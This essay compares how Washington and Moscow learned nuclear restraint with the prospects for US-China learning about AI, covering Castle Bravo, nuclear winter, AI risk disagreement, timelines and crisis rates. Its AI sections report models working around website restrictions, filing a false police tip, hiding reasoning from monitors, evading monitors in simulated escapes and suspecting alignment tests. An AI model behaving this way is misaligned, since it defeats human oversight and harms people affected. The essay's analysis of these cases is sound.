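Andrew Scobell warns in his USIP paper on Cold War analogies that a "cursory and rosy reading" of this history breeds overconfidence in Washington and Beijing. During the Cold War, the superpowers fought many wars through or against smaller countries. Because the Cold War ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union, Americans may start to seek a similar victory over China, while Chinese leaders suspect that this has been the American plan all along. In January 2013, soon after taking power, Xi Jinping asked Communist Party officials why the Soviet Union had disintegrated.

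Scobell is right about overconfidence, and the theory of nuclear stalemate gives another reason to fear it. *Just Like Yesterday?* explains that nuclear weapons discourage even conventional war largely because leaders fear losing control of events. Two governments with perfect control over their forces could fight a limited war fairly safely. If a government wrongly believes it has such control, it loses that reason to be cautious even though the danger remains. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, finds this kind of overconfidence in several nuclear states, including an acute case in France.

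The theory is also less reassuring about Taiwan than about Berlin. The side defending the status quo has an advantage only if both sides agree on what the status quo is. Washington and Moscow more or less agreed about Berlin by the mid-1960s. Over Taiwan, as Scobell notes, each side accuses the other of changing the status quo, and they disagree about what it was.

### Which lessons they learned

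Washington and Moscow did learn, but mostly about means. They were lucky in October 1962. What they learned afterwards made another such crisis less likely, with a good deal of help from secure forces and the settlement in Germany. The main lessons deserve different grades:

- Keep a fast line open. This was simple learning, and shared. Both governments had proposed a link before the Cuban crisis, and the crisis got it built.
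- Avoid direct confrontation. This was also simple, and shared in practice. Both sides already wanted to avoid nuclear war, and the crises taught them how easily they could fail.
- Leave missile defence alone. This was complex learning, and briefly shared. Reagan reopened the question in 1983 with his plan for a shield against missiles, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.
- A nuclear war cannot be won. This was complex, and shared by 1985. The hydrogen bomb and the arrival of Gorbachev probably did more to bring it about than any of the four crises.
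- The other side may really be afraid. Reagan learned this late in 1983, and it changed his approach more than his goals. There is little sign that Soviet leaders drew a similar lesson from the scare.
- Nuclear superiority is worth little. The two sides did not share this lesson. Some Americans drew it from Cuba, while Moscow spent the next decade catching up.
- Consult before raising an alert. Both governments put this in writing in June 1973, and Washington disregarded it that October.

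## Can the danger be seen? Nuclear weapons and AI compared

By 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev could agree that nobody can win a nuclear war, and neither had to explain to the other what such a war would do. People who doubt that the United States and China will learn in the same way about AI often start by arguing that rivals can learn restraint only if both can see the danger. A government that doesn't see it will think restraint gives something up for nothing, and one that sees it but believes its rival doesn't will expect the rival to race ahead.

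"Seeing" a danger covers several things, and a danger can pass on some and fail on others. Its legibility is how far rivals can observe it, measure it and agree on it before it does its worst. That has five parts:

- Visible. People can observe the danger, or a sample of it, while there is still time to act.
- Measurable. They can say how large it is and whether it is growing.
- Attributable. When something goes wrong, they can tell what caused it and whose it was.
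- Agreed. Experts on both sides, working separately, reach similar conclusions.
- Plain to leaders. A president or party secretary without technical training can grasp it.

Nuclear weapons are supposed to pass easily on all five. They did less well than people remember, especially in the first ten years.

### Hiroshima as a bigger air raid

The cause of Hiroshima's destruction was obvious. Hatz notes that the shock briefly led governments to take plans for international control of the bomb seriously.

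Most war planners drew a smaller conclusion. Truman later wrote, in a passage quoted by History News Network, that he had "regarded the bomb as a military weapon" and never doubted that he should use it. The first American plan for a war with the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946, relied on the experience of the Second World War. Bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to destroy Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for an invasion. The planners saw the atomic bomb as a way to speed up the air offensive.

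People who saw the same evidence of destruction at Hiroshima could draw different conclusions about policy. Some believed that the atomic bomb did what conventional bombing already did, with fewer aircraft. This was understandable, because in March 1945 American bombers had killed roughly as many people in Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries as the atomic bomb killed in Hiroshima. Atomic bombs were also scarce at first, and Nye notes that strategists therefore thought it wasteful to use them on anything but cities. Brodie looked at the same evidence in 1946 and decided that the only sensible purpose of such weapons was to prevent war.

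### Castle Bravo

The hydrogen bomb made the older view much harder to hold. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded one at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the planners expected an explosion of about 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT) but got 15 megatons, a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The usual explanation is that the designers expected one form of lithium in the fuel to stay inert, but it reacted.

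The bomb went off on an islet in a coral reef, so it threw up a huge amount of radioactive debris, which fell on inhabited islands. The United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but only after leaving those on two of the atolls under the fallout for two days. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of 1961 was more than three times as powerful but did far less radiological harm, because its fireball never touched the ground. So even the size of an explosion was a poor guide to the danger.

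Washington had not intended the public to learn much about any of this. The public found out when a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, or *Lucky Dragon*, returned to port on 14 March with 23 contaminated men, one of whom died that September. The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, held a press conference at the end of March to calm the public, and said there that a hydrogen bomb could be made large enough to destroy any city.

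Castle Bravo is about the closest nuclear history comes to a warning shot, a limited incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. People drew different lessons from it. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and a movement grew that eventually helped produce the 1963 test ban. The American embassy in Tokyo suspected Communist influence and asked the Japanese government about the fishermen's politics, which turned out to be unremarkable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a moratorium but rejected it within two months, arguing that the United States was ahead and that Moscow could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement.

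### Churchill, Malenkov and Khrushchev

Winston Churchill, then prime minister, became alarmed in February 1954, two weeks before the test, when an American congressman, Sterling Cole, gave the first full public account of what hydrogen bombs could do. Churchill at once wrote to Eisenhower. Claremont Review of Books' *Addendum to Eisenhower's New Look* quotes the letter, in which he said that four or five of the latest bombs would kill several million people in London. Washington had stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain, its closest ally, in 1946, so Britain was learning about the danger from a politician's speech.

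A year later Churchill explained his thinking to Parliament (Hansard, 1955). He said that the atomic bomb, for all its terrors, had left events within human control, but that with the hydrogen bomb "the entire foundation of human affairs was revolutionised". He described how fallout would poison people through their food, and said there was no absolute defence. In the same speech he announced that Britain was building a hydrogen bomb. He hoped that deterrents, if leaders "on both sides" understood them well, would make safety "the sturdy child of terror". This is an early statement of the idea that peace depends on both rivals seeing the danger. Churchill admitted that deterrence would not cover a lunatic, or a dictator in the mood Hitler was in at the end.

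Soviet scientists reached a similar view at almost the same time. A study by Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) describes a March 1954 paper by four senior physicists, including Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme. The physicists warned that defence against hydrogen bombs was practically impossible and that exploding about a hundred of them would make life impossible over the whole globe. This almost certainly overstated the effect, since the nuclear powers later exploded several hundred megatons in atmospheric tests. The physicists drafted their warning as an article for publication, but someone in the leadership, presumably Khrushchev or Molotov, blocked it.

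Premier Georgy Malenkov may have known what the physicists thought. On 12 March, a day after news broke of the evacuations in the Marshall Islands, he said publicly that a war with the United States would mean "the end of world civilization". TIME's *THE COLD WAR* observed that this was new to the Soviet public, whose leaders had always told them that such a war would destroy only capitalism.

Malenkov's colleagues made him take back the remark. In January 1955 Khrushchev called it "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die, and suggested issuing coffins instead. Khrushchev's attack is hard to reconcile with his story of losing sleep over the facts when he became party leader in 1953. Either he understood them later than he remembered, or he already understood them and attacked Malenkov because he wanted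 his power. Smirnov and Zubok leave the question open. In 1956, a year after Malenkov's demotion, Khrushchev got the party congress to drop the doctrine that another world war was inevitable, although Molotov went on resisting his foreign policy until 1957.

British and Soviet leaders recognized the danger within about two years of the first deliverable hydrogen bombs, which is fast for a change of belief. But the first Soviet leader to say so openly could still suffer politically, and Khrushchev, despite understanding the danger, threatened Britain and France with missiles during the Suez crisis in November 1956.

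### Half a century without fire

American planners did worse at measuring the danger. Fire did much of the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet for more than fifty years American war plans counted only damage from blast. The sociologist Lynn Eden studied why in a book described on CISAC's *Whole World on Fire* page. Because the Air Force had built its doctrine around precision bombing of particular buildings, it learned to predict blast very well. Nobody put similar effort into fire, which seemed too irregular to calculate. By the time some researchers could show that a modern weapon's fires would often destroy far more than its blast, the planning routines were fixed. Planners nearly added fire damage in the early 1990s.

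The omission of fire mattered because a plan that leaves it out underestimates the damage and so requires more weapons. *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (Eden 2020) explains that planners receive a goal for each class of target, such as a 90 per cent chance of severe damage, and assign warheads to reach it. If only 70 of every 100 targets suffer severe damage in a simulation, planners must use more warheads or larger ones, or aim them differently. Civilian deaths do not appear in the formulas, because killing civilians is not an objective of the plan.

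Not everyone accepts all of Eden's argument. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, describes Eden's scenario of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. A reviewer in Physics Today's *Whole World on Fire* replied that an Air Force planner would have chosen a higher burst to maximise blast damage. The reviewer also saw no conspiracy, since nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires until the 1980s. That is a fair defence of the planners, but it supports Eden's main point that an organisation measured what it knew how to measure and then treated the result as the size of the danger.

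The largest effect of nuclear war was the last to be identified. Thirty-eight years after Hiroshima, Turco and several colleagues argued in *Nuclear winter* (1983) that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and bring months of freezing temperatures. They thought even a 100-megaton war might severely affect the climate. If they were right, a country's own attack could destroy it even if it won the war, and no leader in the Berlin and Cuban crises knew about what might have been the worst consequence of failure.

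Scientists still disagree about how severely a nuclear war would cool the climate. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that they divide largely by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American weapons tend to stress the uncertainties. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), ordered by Congress, did not settle the matter because its committee found that too much was unknown, above all how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. Ross plainly sympathises with the university scientists, but the pattern he describes would be a reason to question the impartiality of both sides.

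None of this stopped the superpowers from being afraid, because the dangers they agreed on were bad enough even without the effects of soot. In its *Report to the President and the National Security Council* (1956), the Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development warned Eisenhower that an attack causing 50 million casualties might well end in "national disintegration". After a secret briefing on the likely death toll, Kennedy remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race," according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

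The original claim is therefore too strong. Rivals can learn restraint without agreeing on exactly how bad the worst case would be, but they do need to agree that it would be worse than losing the contest.

### What people can observe about AI

The hydrogen bomb's ability and its danger were nearly the same thing, so anyone who saw one explode knew what it would do to a city. AI's abilities are also visible to the public, but they don't show whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance. That depends on how the model tends to act without exact instructions, which people have to infer from tests and accidents.

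Some evidence of this kind appeared in October 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Anthropic reported that Claude had taken actions nobody intended on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case in July, a small version of Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

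Anthropic judged the impact minimal, and it probably was. But the case is discouraging as a test of whether the danger can be seen. The police had marked the tip as spam. The company took about two months to detect and report what had happened, a delay the police called "unacceptable". A radiation counter could have detected the *Lucky Dragon*'s cargo in a minute, but here the evidence looked like ordinary internet junk, and outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of where it came from.

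Measurement may also be getting harder. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Much AI monitoring relies on a person or another program reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The institute found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what it shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. An early version of one Claude model considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it does what its makers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise, so a good result is hard to interpret.

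These tests were artificial, and in some of them the models were following instructions. They don't show that any model wants to escape. But they do suggest that observers may learn less from a more capable model, unlike at Castle Bravo, where a larger explosion taught them more.

Rivals also have to see each other's programmes. During the Cold War each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from the radioactive dust, which Maultsby was collecting in October 1962. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing equipment. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, so large projects are currently fairly visible, though they warn that this could change. A satellite can show that a building full of chips exists, but not what the model inside is able or inclined to do, which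 even its owners may not know.

### One technology, estimates from nothing to near-certainty

Churchill's advisers and Kurchatov's colleagues worked in secret from each other, but they agreed about the danger of the hydrogen bomb, allowing for some exaggeration. AI researchers disagree deeply about the danger of AI, even though they read the same papers and often work in the same city.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for over two decades. They think human extinction is likely if companies build superintelligence soon with anything like present methods, but they concede that there may be no consensus for the worldwide halt they want. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest, for work that underlies modern AI, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening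 humanity was "complete B.S." Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with LeCun, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent.

Surveys find the same spread among less famous people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Most respondents also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The survey dates from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The figures are also guesses, because nobody has a method for calculating them. A physicist in 1954 could calculate a hydrogen bomb's blast from its yield, though not its fires or fallout.

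The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) tested whether 22 people who disagreed about the danger would converge if they discussed it at length. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly people with a good record of forecasting world events, put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. Their views on the very long run were closer, so some of their disagreement was about timing.

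Nuclear scientists also disagreed about nuclear winter, and deterrence survived. But everyone in that argument accepted that a nuclear war would kill tens of millions of people before any effect on the climate. People who disagree about AI do not agree on a minimum level of harm.

### If the danger is smaller than people fear

The sceptics may be right, in which case the United States and China have less to learn. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories and offices had to reorganise before they could use it. They argue that even if a model improves quickly in the laboratory, its effects can spread slowly, which gives society time to find and correct mistakes. They expect accidents and misuse, and would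 handle them by ordinary means such as safety engineering, regulation and better defences. They also think that treating AI as an approaching superintelligence could do harm by justifying measures that concentrate power.

AI has progressed faster since then than most sceptics expected, and any version of this view that relied on AI remaining weak is now hard to defend. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument was mainly about how quickly institutions adopt a technology and how much control they keep over it, and impressive test results do not refute that. The October incidents fit their argument reasonably well, since a company found a fault, restricted its systems and published what had happened.

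The sceptics' argument is weaker when governments are rivals. Slow adoption protects people only if governments are willing to adopt AI slowly, and a government that fears falling behind may give AI access to its networks and weapons before anyone has fixed its faults. So even on the sceptics' view, two rivals would have something to learn, though the lessons would be more like those of aviation safety than those of arms control.

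An exaggerated danger can also restrain people. Kurchatov's warning that a hundred hydrogen bombs could end all life was probably wrong, but it seems to have done good anyway. Reagan became more careful because he believed Soviet leaders feared an attack, though historians still dispute how deep that fear was. A false alarm about AI would do more harm, because governments would give up medical and economic benefits that hydrogen bombs never offered.

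### How officials describe it

The United States and China have endorsed the same description of the danger at least once. In November 2023, both joined the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It said that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. Twenty-eight countries signed the declaration, which did not commit them to any action. They agreed only on wording, as with the phrase "strategic stability" in the START treaty.

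After the administration changed, American officials shifted their emphasis. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. It did call for the government to test advanced models for national security risks, mostly the risk that an enemy might use AI for cyberattacks or for help with making weapons.

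Chinese officials speak more readily about losing control of the technology itself. A Chinese standards committee published a safety framework in September 2024 that listed the risk of AI "attempting to seize control from humans". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that disorderly competition between countries could make AI a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Xi Jinping told the party leadership that April that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks.

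Neither government's public statements are good evidence of what it believes about the danger, and both governments' private papers may stay closed for decades. Beijing may seem to see the danger more clearly, but a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down, and China has not slowed its own companies much. American officials have the opposite interest. The Joint Chiefs made the leader's argument against slowing down when they turned down a test moratorium in 1954.

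### The part that people can measure

Cyberattack is the exception to much of this. Nye noted in 2011 that cyber strategists had an advantage over nuclear ones, because constant attacks by hackers, criminals and spies gave them evidence of which attacks and defences worked. Testers can now also build an imitation company network, have an AI model attack it and record how far it gets.

The UK AI Security Institute reported such a test on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two models, from the American company OpenAI, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never managed it. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The network had no active defenders, the models' usual safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models some extra access, so a real company's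 network might be harder to break into. But the result is a measurable increase that a sceptic can examine and a rival can try to reproduce with its own models.

Four days later, in a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models, and both had told the US government before the announcement. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newest American standards were unaffected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

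This persuaded people quickly. On 2 December, the National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. People could see the problem without accepting a theory about superintelligence, and two competing companies had found it independently.

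However, it persuaded officials of something fairly narrow, that they should replace some old cryptography sooner. Someone could accept that completely and still think that AI will remain under control. The secrecy also limits who can learn from it. Withholding a method for breaking codes is sensible, but a cryptographer in Beijing who has not seen the work can't check it, and might reasonably wonder whether American spies are already using it. In the terms used earlier, the danger became agreed and plain to leaders on one side first.

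Governments can measure cyber danger better than other AI dangers, but they may not know who attacked them. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, as Nye points out, whereas an intruder can leave hidden code in a power grid for years, and the code may be hard to trace afterwards. Companies that suffer a break-in also have good commercial reasons to keep it quiet.

### Would a warning shot settle it?

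Many people on both sides of the argument expect an accident to settle it. They reason that governments that ignore a probability will respond to a disaster, just as abstract warnings about fallout had little effect until 23 fishermen came home sick. Nye reports that one participant concluded at the end of a conference on cyber security that something bad would have to happen before markets priced it properly. If an AI system did serious harm on its own, and records proved it, the worried and the sceptical would have a fact they agreed on for the first time.

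The last seventy years give some reasons to doubt that a visible disaster would teach rivals the same lesson. After the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in 1983, each government took the event as confirmation of what it already believed about the other. The 1986 explosion of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl was highly visible, yet estimates of the early deaths it caused still range from hundreds to tens of thousands. Many foreigners decided that it was mainly a lesson about the Soviet system. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) applies that lesson to China, blaming the accident on simple safety failures made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling" and warning that Beijing's haste could invite something similar with AI. That may well be true, but an American who already thinks so will take a Chinese AI disaster as a lesson about China, and Chinese officials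 could easily blame an American one on the greed of private companies.

The October incidents were small, but people could divide over them in the same way. To someone worried about control, a model that works around restrictions on a government website is an early sign of something much worse. A sceptic sees a software fault that did almost no harm and that the company fixed by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. Both readings fit the facts. Someone who already wants to move fast could also conclude that a careful country should develop advanced AI before a careless one does. In at least one formal model of an AI race, warning shots do not slow the race down.

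The forecasters in the 2024 study tried to name the evidence that would change their minds by 2030. They were twenty percentage points apart, and they expected one of the best questions they found to narrow that gap by only about one point. Seeing an actual disaster might change their minds more than imagining one did, but it is a poor sign that such careful people could not think of a better test.

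Castle Bravo made the danger more visible than most incidents did, for reasons that seem fairly specific to that case. The victims came from a third country, whose doctors and scientists could examine the evidence and had no duty to keep it secret. Both rivals were building the same kind of bomb, so neither could treat the accident as the other's failing alone. Even so, they took nine years to agree on a test ban.

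An AI incident might meet the second condition, since American and Chinese companies train their models in broadly similar ways. The first is harder to meet because the evidence would probably sit on one company's servers, which is a reason for governments to report incidents to each other. The incident most likely to convince both governments of the danger is a large cyberattack by an AI acting on its own, with foreign victims who kept good records. Many researchers would care more about a model caught deceiving its developers in a laboratory, but that would probably convince hardly anyone else.

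## How much time rivals had, and how much AI may leave

Washington and Moscow took nine years to get from Castle Bravo to a test ban, which was fairly quick for nuclear diplomacy. The United States and China may have less time to learn about advanced AI. Some of the people building it expect it to match human abilities within three years, though other forecasters expect this to take decades.

### Eighteen years to a hotline

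A timeline of the nuclear rivalry could start with Hiroshima in August 1945 or with the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949. The later date is fairer to the two governments, because only the United States had the bomb before then.

| Agreement | Date | Years since Hiroshima | Years since the Soviet test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | 18 | 14 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 18 | 14 |
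| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | 23 | 19 |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | September 1971 | 26 | 22 |
| SALT I | May 1972 | 27 | 23 |
| Joint statement that nobody can win a nuclear war | November 1985 | 40 | 36 |
| Risk reduction centres | September 1987 | 42 | 38 |

Nye found that formal cooperation took more than two decades, which fits if it began with SALT I, the first agreement to limit the weapons themselves. In *Controlling Cyber Conflict* (2017), he counted the test ban as the first arms control agreement and put the figure at about two decades. Changing minds took most of that time. Once both governments wanted a hotline, they had one working within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis.

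It is less clear when to start counting for AI. Nye faced the same problem with cyber security and chose the late 1990s, when economies came to depend on the internet, over the 1970s, when the internet began. By similar reasoning, AI's start date might be November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many officials began to pay attention. By that count, the United States and China have had four years. Four years after the Soviet test, Washington and Moscow still had no agreement on nuclear weapons.

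The United States and China have done slightly better on paper. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

### Forecasts from next year to 2050

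During the Cold War a new military capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, written in 2024, contrasted this with AI, where new capabilities were arriving every few months.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. By AGI, he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his estimate earlier in the year was three to five years, although other outlets give different figures. That month he also reportedly warned that a serious security incident would happen within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards. If the incident came at the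 end of those two years and AGI arrived within three, governments would have at most a year to learn from it first.

Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) contains a more alarming forecast. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

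These short forecasts rest partly on signs that AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4 per cent in their most aggressive model. They reasonably took the surprise as a reason to expect AI sooner, but a forecast that changes so much in three months could also change back.

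Sceptical forecasters expect far more time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put the date at 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to beat a highly skilled professional at nearly every kind of desk work and cost no more than five times as much.

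Individual researchers also disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, but still thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, put that chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either chance was high enough to need a plan.

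The sceptics have recently underestimated AI progress. The same panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been the most pessimistic and company leaders slightly too optimistic. When leaders said something would take six months, it was safer to assume six to 18 months.

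Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives two to nine years. This estimate is crude, because accuracy on short forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy on long ones. But even nine years is less time than Washington and Moscow took to get from the first Soviet nuclear test to the hotline. Erdil's median forecast of 2040 would leave almost exactly as much time as they took.

### Years to learn, minutes to decide

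Having too few years before a crisis limits how far governments can change their beliefs and agree on rules. A shortage of minutes or days during the crisis is a different problem, because it limits how well leaders can use what they already know.

The time available for decisions shrank during the Cold War, from Kennedy's thirteen days in 1962 to the six minutes that Andropov feared a Pershing II would give Moscow. Nye wrote in 2011 that a defender in cyber security might have 300 milliseconds to disarm hostile software after detecting that it is about to attack. Nobody can consult a president in that time, so governments would have to work out rules beforehand and give commanders or machines the authority to act under them.

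AI could create similar problems for nuclear-armed rivals. American and Chinese security experts told Reuters, in the story The Jerusalem Post carried, that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network might leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how this could escalate. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

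Petrov had minutes in 1983 and used them to question whether the alarm was real. An automatic defence can check for a false alarm only if its designers built it to. Governments can learn almost nothing during a very fast crisis, so the years of preparation matter more. Some AI crises could be slow, though. If spies reported that a rival was close to superintelligence, leaders might argue for months about what to do.

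### Four crises in three years

The superpowers had four major crises in the 35 years from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to Able Archer in 1983, counting the whole dispute over Berlin as one. The following calculation only illustrates what that rate would mean for AI.

Four crises in 35 years is an average of 0.11 a year, or 0.34 in three years, the upper end of Hassabis's forecast. If crises occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of having none in three years is *e* raised to minus 0.34, or 71 per cent.

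| Time available | Forecast it matches | Average number of crises | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Hassabis | 0.34 | 71% |
| 14 years | Erdil's median | 1.6 | 20% |
| 24 years | The expert panel's median | 2.7 | 6% |

On the shortest forecast, then, the United States and China would probably have no crisis to learn from. For them to have four in three years, crises would have to come about twelve times as often. The two countries would also have to survive all four. Their chance of doing so would be 92 per cent if each crisis carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster (0.98 to the fourth power), and 66 per cent if each carried a 10 per cent risk.

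Several of the assumptions are weak:

- Constant rate. Crises come in clusters. Khrushchev's Berlin ultimatum and the Cuban missile crisis fell within four years. At that rate, the chance of three quiet years is only 22 per cent.
- A known rate. Four events are too few to measure one well. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.29 crises a year, so the chance of none in three years could be anywhere from 42 to 91 per cent.
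- Equal risk. If the risk starts at 10 per cent but halves with each crisis because the governments learn, they survive all four 82 per cent of the time. If it starts at 2 per cent and doubles because they grow bolder, the figure is 73 per cent.
- Four crises needed. One might be enough, since Cuba probably taught the superpowers more than the other three did. The chance of at least one in three years is 29 per cent.
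- Similar crises. Nobody knows whether rivalry over AI produces crises at anything like the nuclear rate. Companies and governments use AI every day, so it has many more opportunities to go wrong.

The doubling figure reflects Leng's evidence and is the most worrying variation, because in it the governments learn the wrong lesson from each success. But the main difficulty, whatever the exact numbers, is that governments in a short period either gain little experience or face a lot of danger.

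Crises that came close together would also leave little time to act on the lessons of each one. Four crises in three years would come about nine months apart. At that pace, the next crisis after Cuba would have arrived before the hotline was working.

A short timeline could also weaken the learning from repeated dealings that Nye describes, which works only when the future matters to both rivals. A government that expects superintelligence in three years, and expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage, has less reason to care how its rival will treat it in ten years.

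### Lessons that go out of date

The United States and China can learn some lessons from others rather than from their own experience. India and Pakistan met in Lahore to discuss reducing nuclear risks only nine months after their 1998 tests. They reached an agreement on nuclear accidents after nine years, while the superpowers took 22. But restraint did not come as quickly as the agreements. Pakistani troops were already crossing towards Kargil when the two prime ministers met.

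An inherited lesson may also be out of date. The strategists of 1946 assumed atomic bombs would stay scarce and be carried by bombers. Within about ten years, the hydrogen bomb had made destructive power practically unlimited. According to Nye, its most revolutionary effect was to let engineers fit great power into a small warhead, which an intercontinental missile could deliver in less than an hour. Strategists began to worry that a surprise attack would destroy a small arsenal. Both sides' arsenals grew enormously, and planners devised elaborate ways to attack the other side's weapons.

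American doctrine changed with the technology and with each new president. ChinaTalk, drawing on the historian Hal Brands, says Eisenhower relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation partly to save money on conventional forces. Kennedy thought the threat was useless against small wars and spent more on conventional forces. Lessons also reached the two capitals at different times. When McNamara urged Kosygin in 1967 to give up missile defence, Kosygin angrily replied, "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!" Five years later, both governments signed the treaty limiting it. If the important technology had changed completely in those five years, Moscow might have accepted the argument just as it stopped being relevant.

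SALT I began to go out of date almost as soon as the two governments signed it, because it limited only launchers, and engineers were learning to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. ChinaTalk also points out that nuclear technology had stabilized in one important respect by the 1970s, because each side could already destroy the other and further improvements did not change that. AI has not stabilized in any comparable way.

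Some lessons about AI are already becoming outdated. A treaty that relied on inspectors reading a model's written reasoning might have failed within a couple of years, because the newest models increasingly work without it.

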